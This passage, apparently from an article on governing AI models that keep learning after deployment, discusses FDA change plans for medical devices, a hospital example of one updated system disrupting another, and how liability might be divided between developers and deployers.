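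A manufacturer could plan to recalibrate a scan-reading model for new equipment and test each version before release. It would be much harder to write a specific plan for learning from any text that the model predicts badly. The FDA's plans also apply only to medical devices, so they don't limit how an ordinary chatbot learns.

An update that follows an approved plan can still cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide when to alert staff afterwards. A planned update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alert system was calibrated to the old scores and may now work less well. Nobody has changed the alert system, so rules that apply to each system separately could miss the problem.

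### Who is liable for what the model learned

If a model that keeps learning causes harm, the cause could be its original training, something it learned from users, or both. The Oxford initiative points out that liability usually depends on a decision that somebody made. With live updates, that decision may be the developer's choice of learning rule, made long before the harmful answer.

In an opinion article in Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan proposes dividing liability for a model that keeps learning in the way responsibility for electricity supply is divided. A power company is responsible for the supply up to the customer's meter, and the household for the wiring and appliances beyond it. Similarly, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and would then not be liable for what users teach the model. A company that deploys such a model would be strictly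 liable, so it would pay for any resulting harm even if it had taken precautions.

His main example is a law firm whose private model learns from the firm's opinions and its partners' corrections. The division makes some sense there, because the firm chooses the training material. It makes less sense for a shared model, where one customer's false claim can harm another customer and the developer's gate determines which messages change the weights. Strict liability would also be harsh on a small company that can't inspect the updates. The first condition is hard to meet, since no one has shown that any existing method preserves refusals through months of unsupervised updates.
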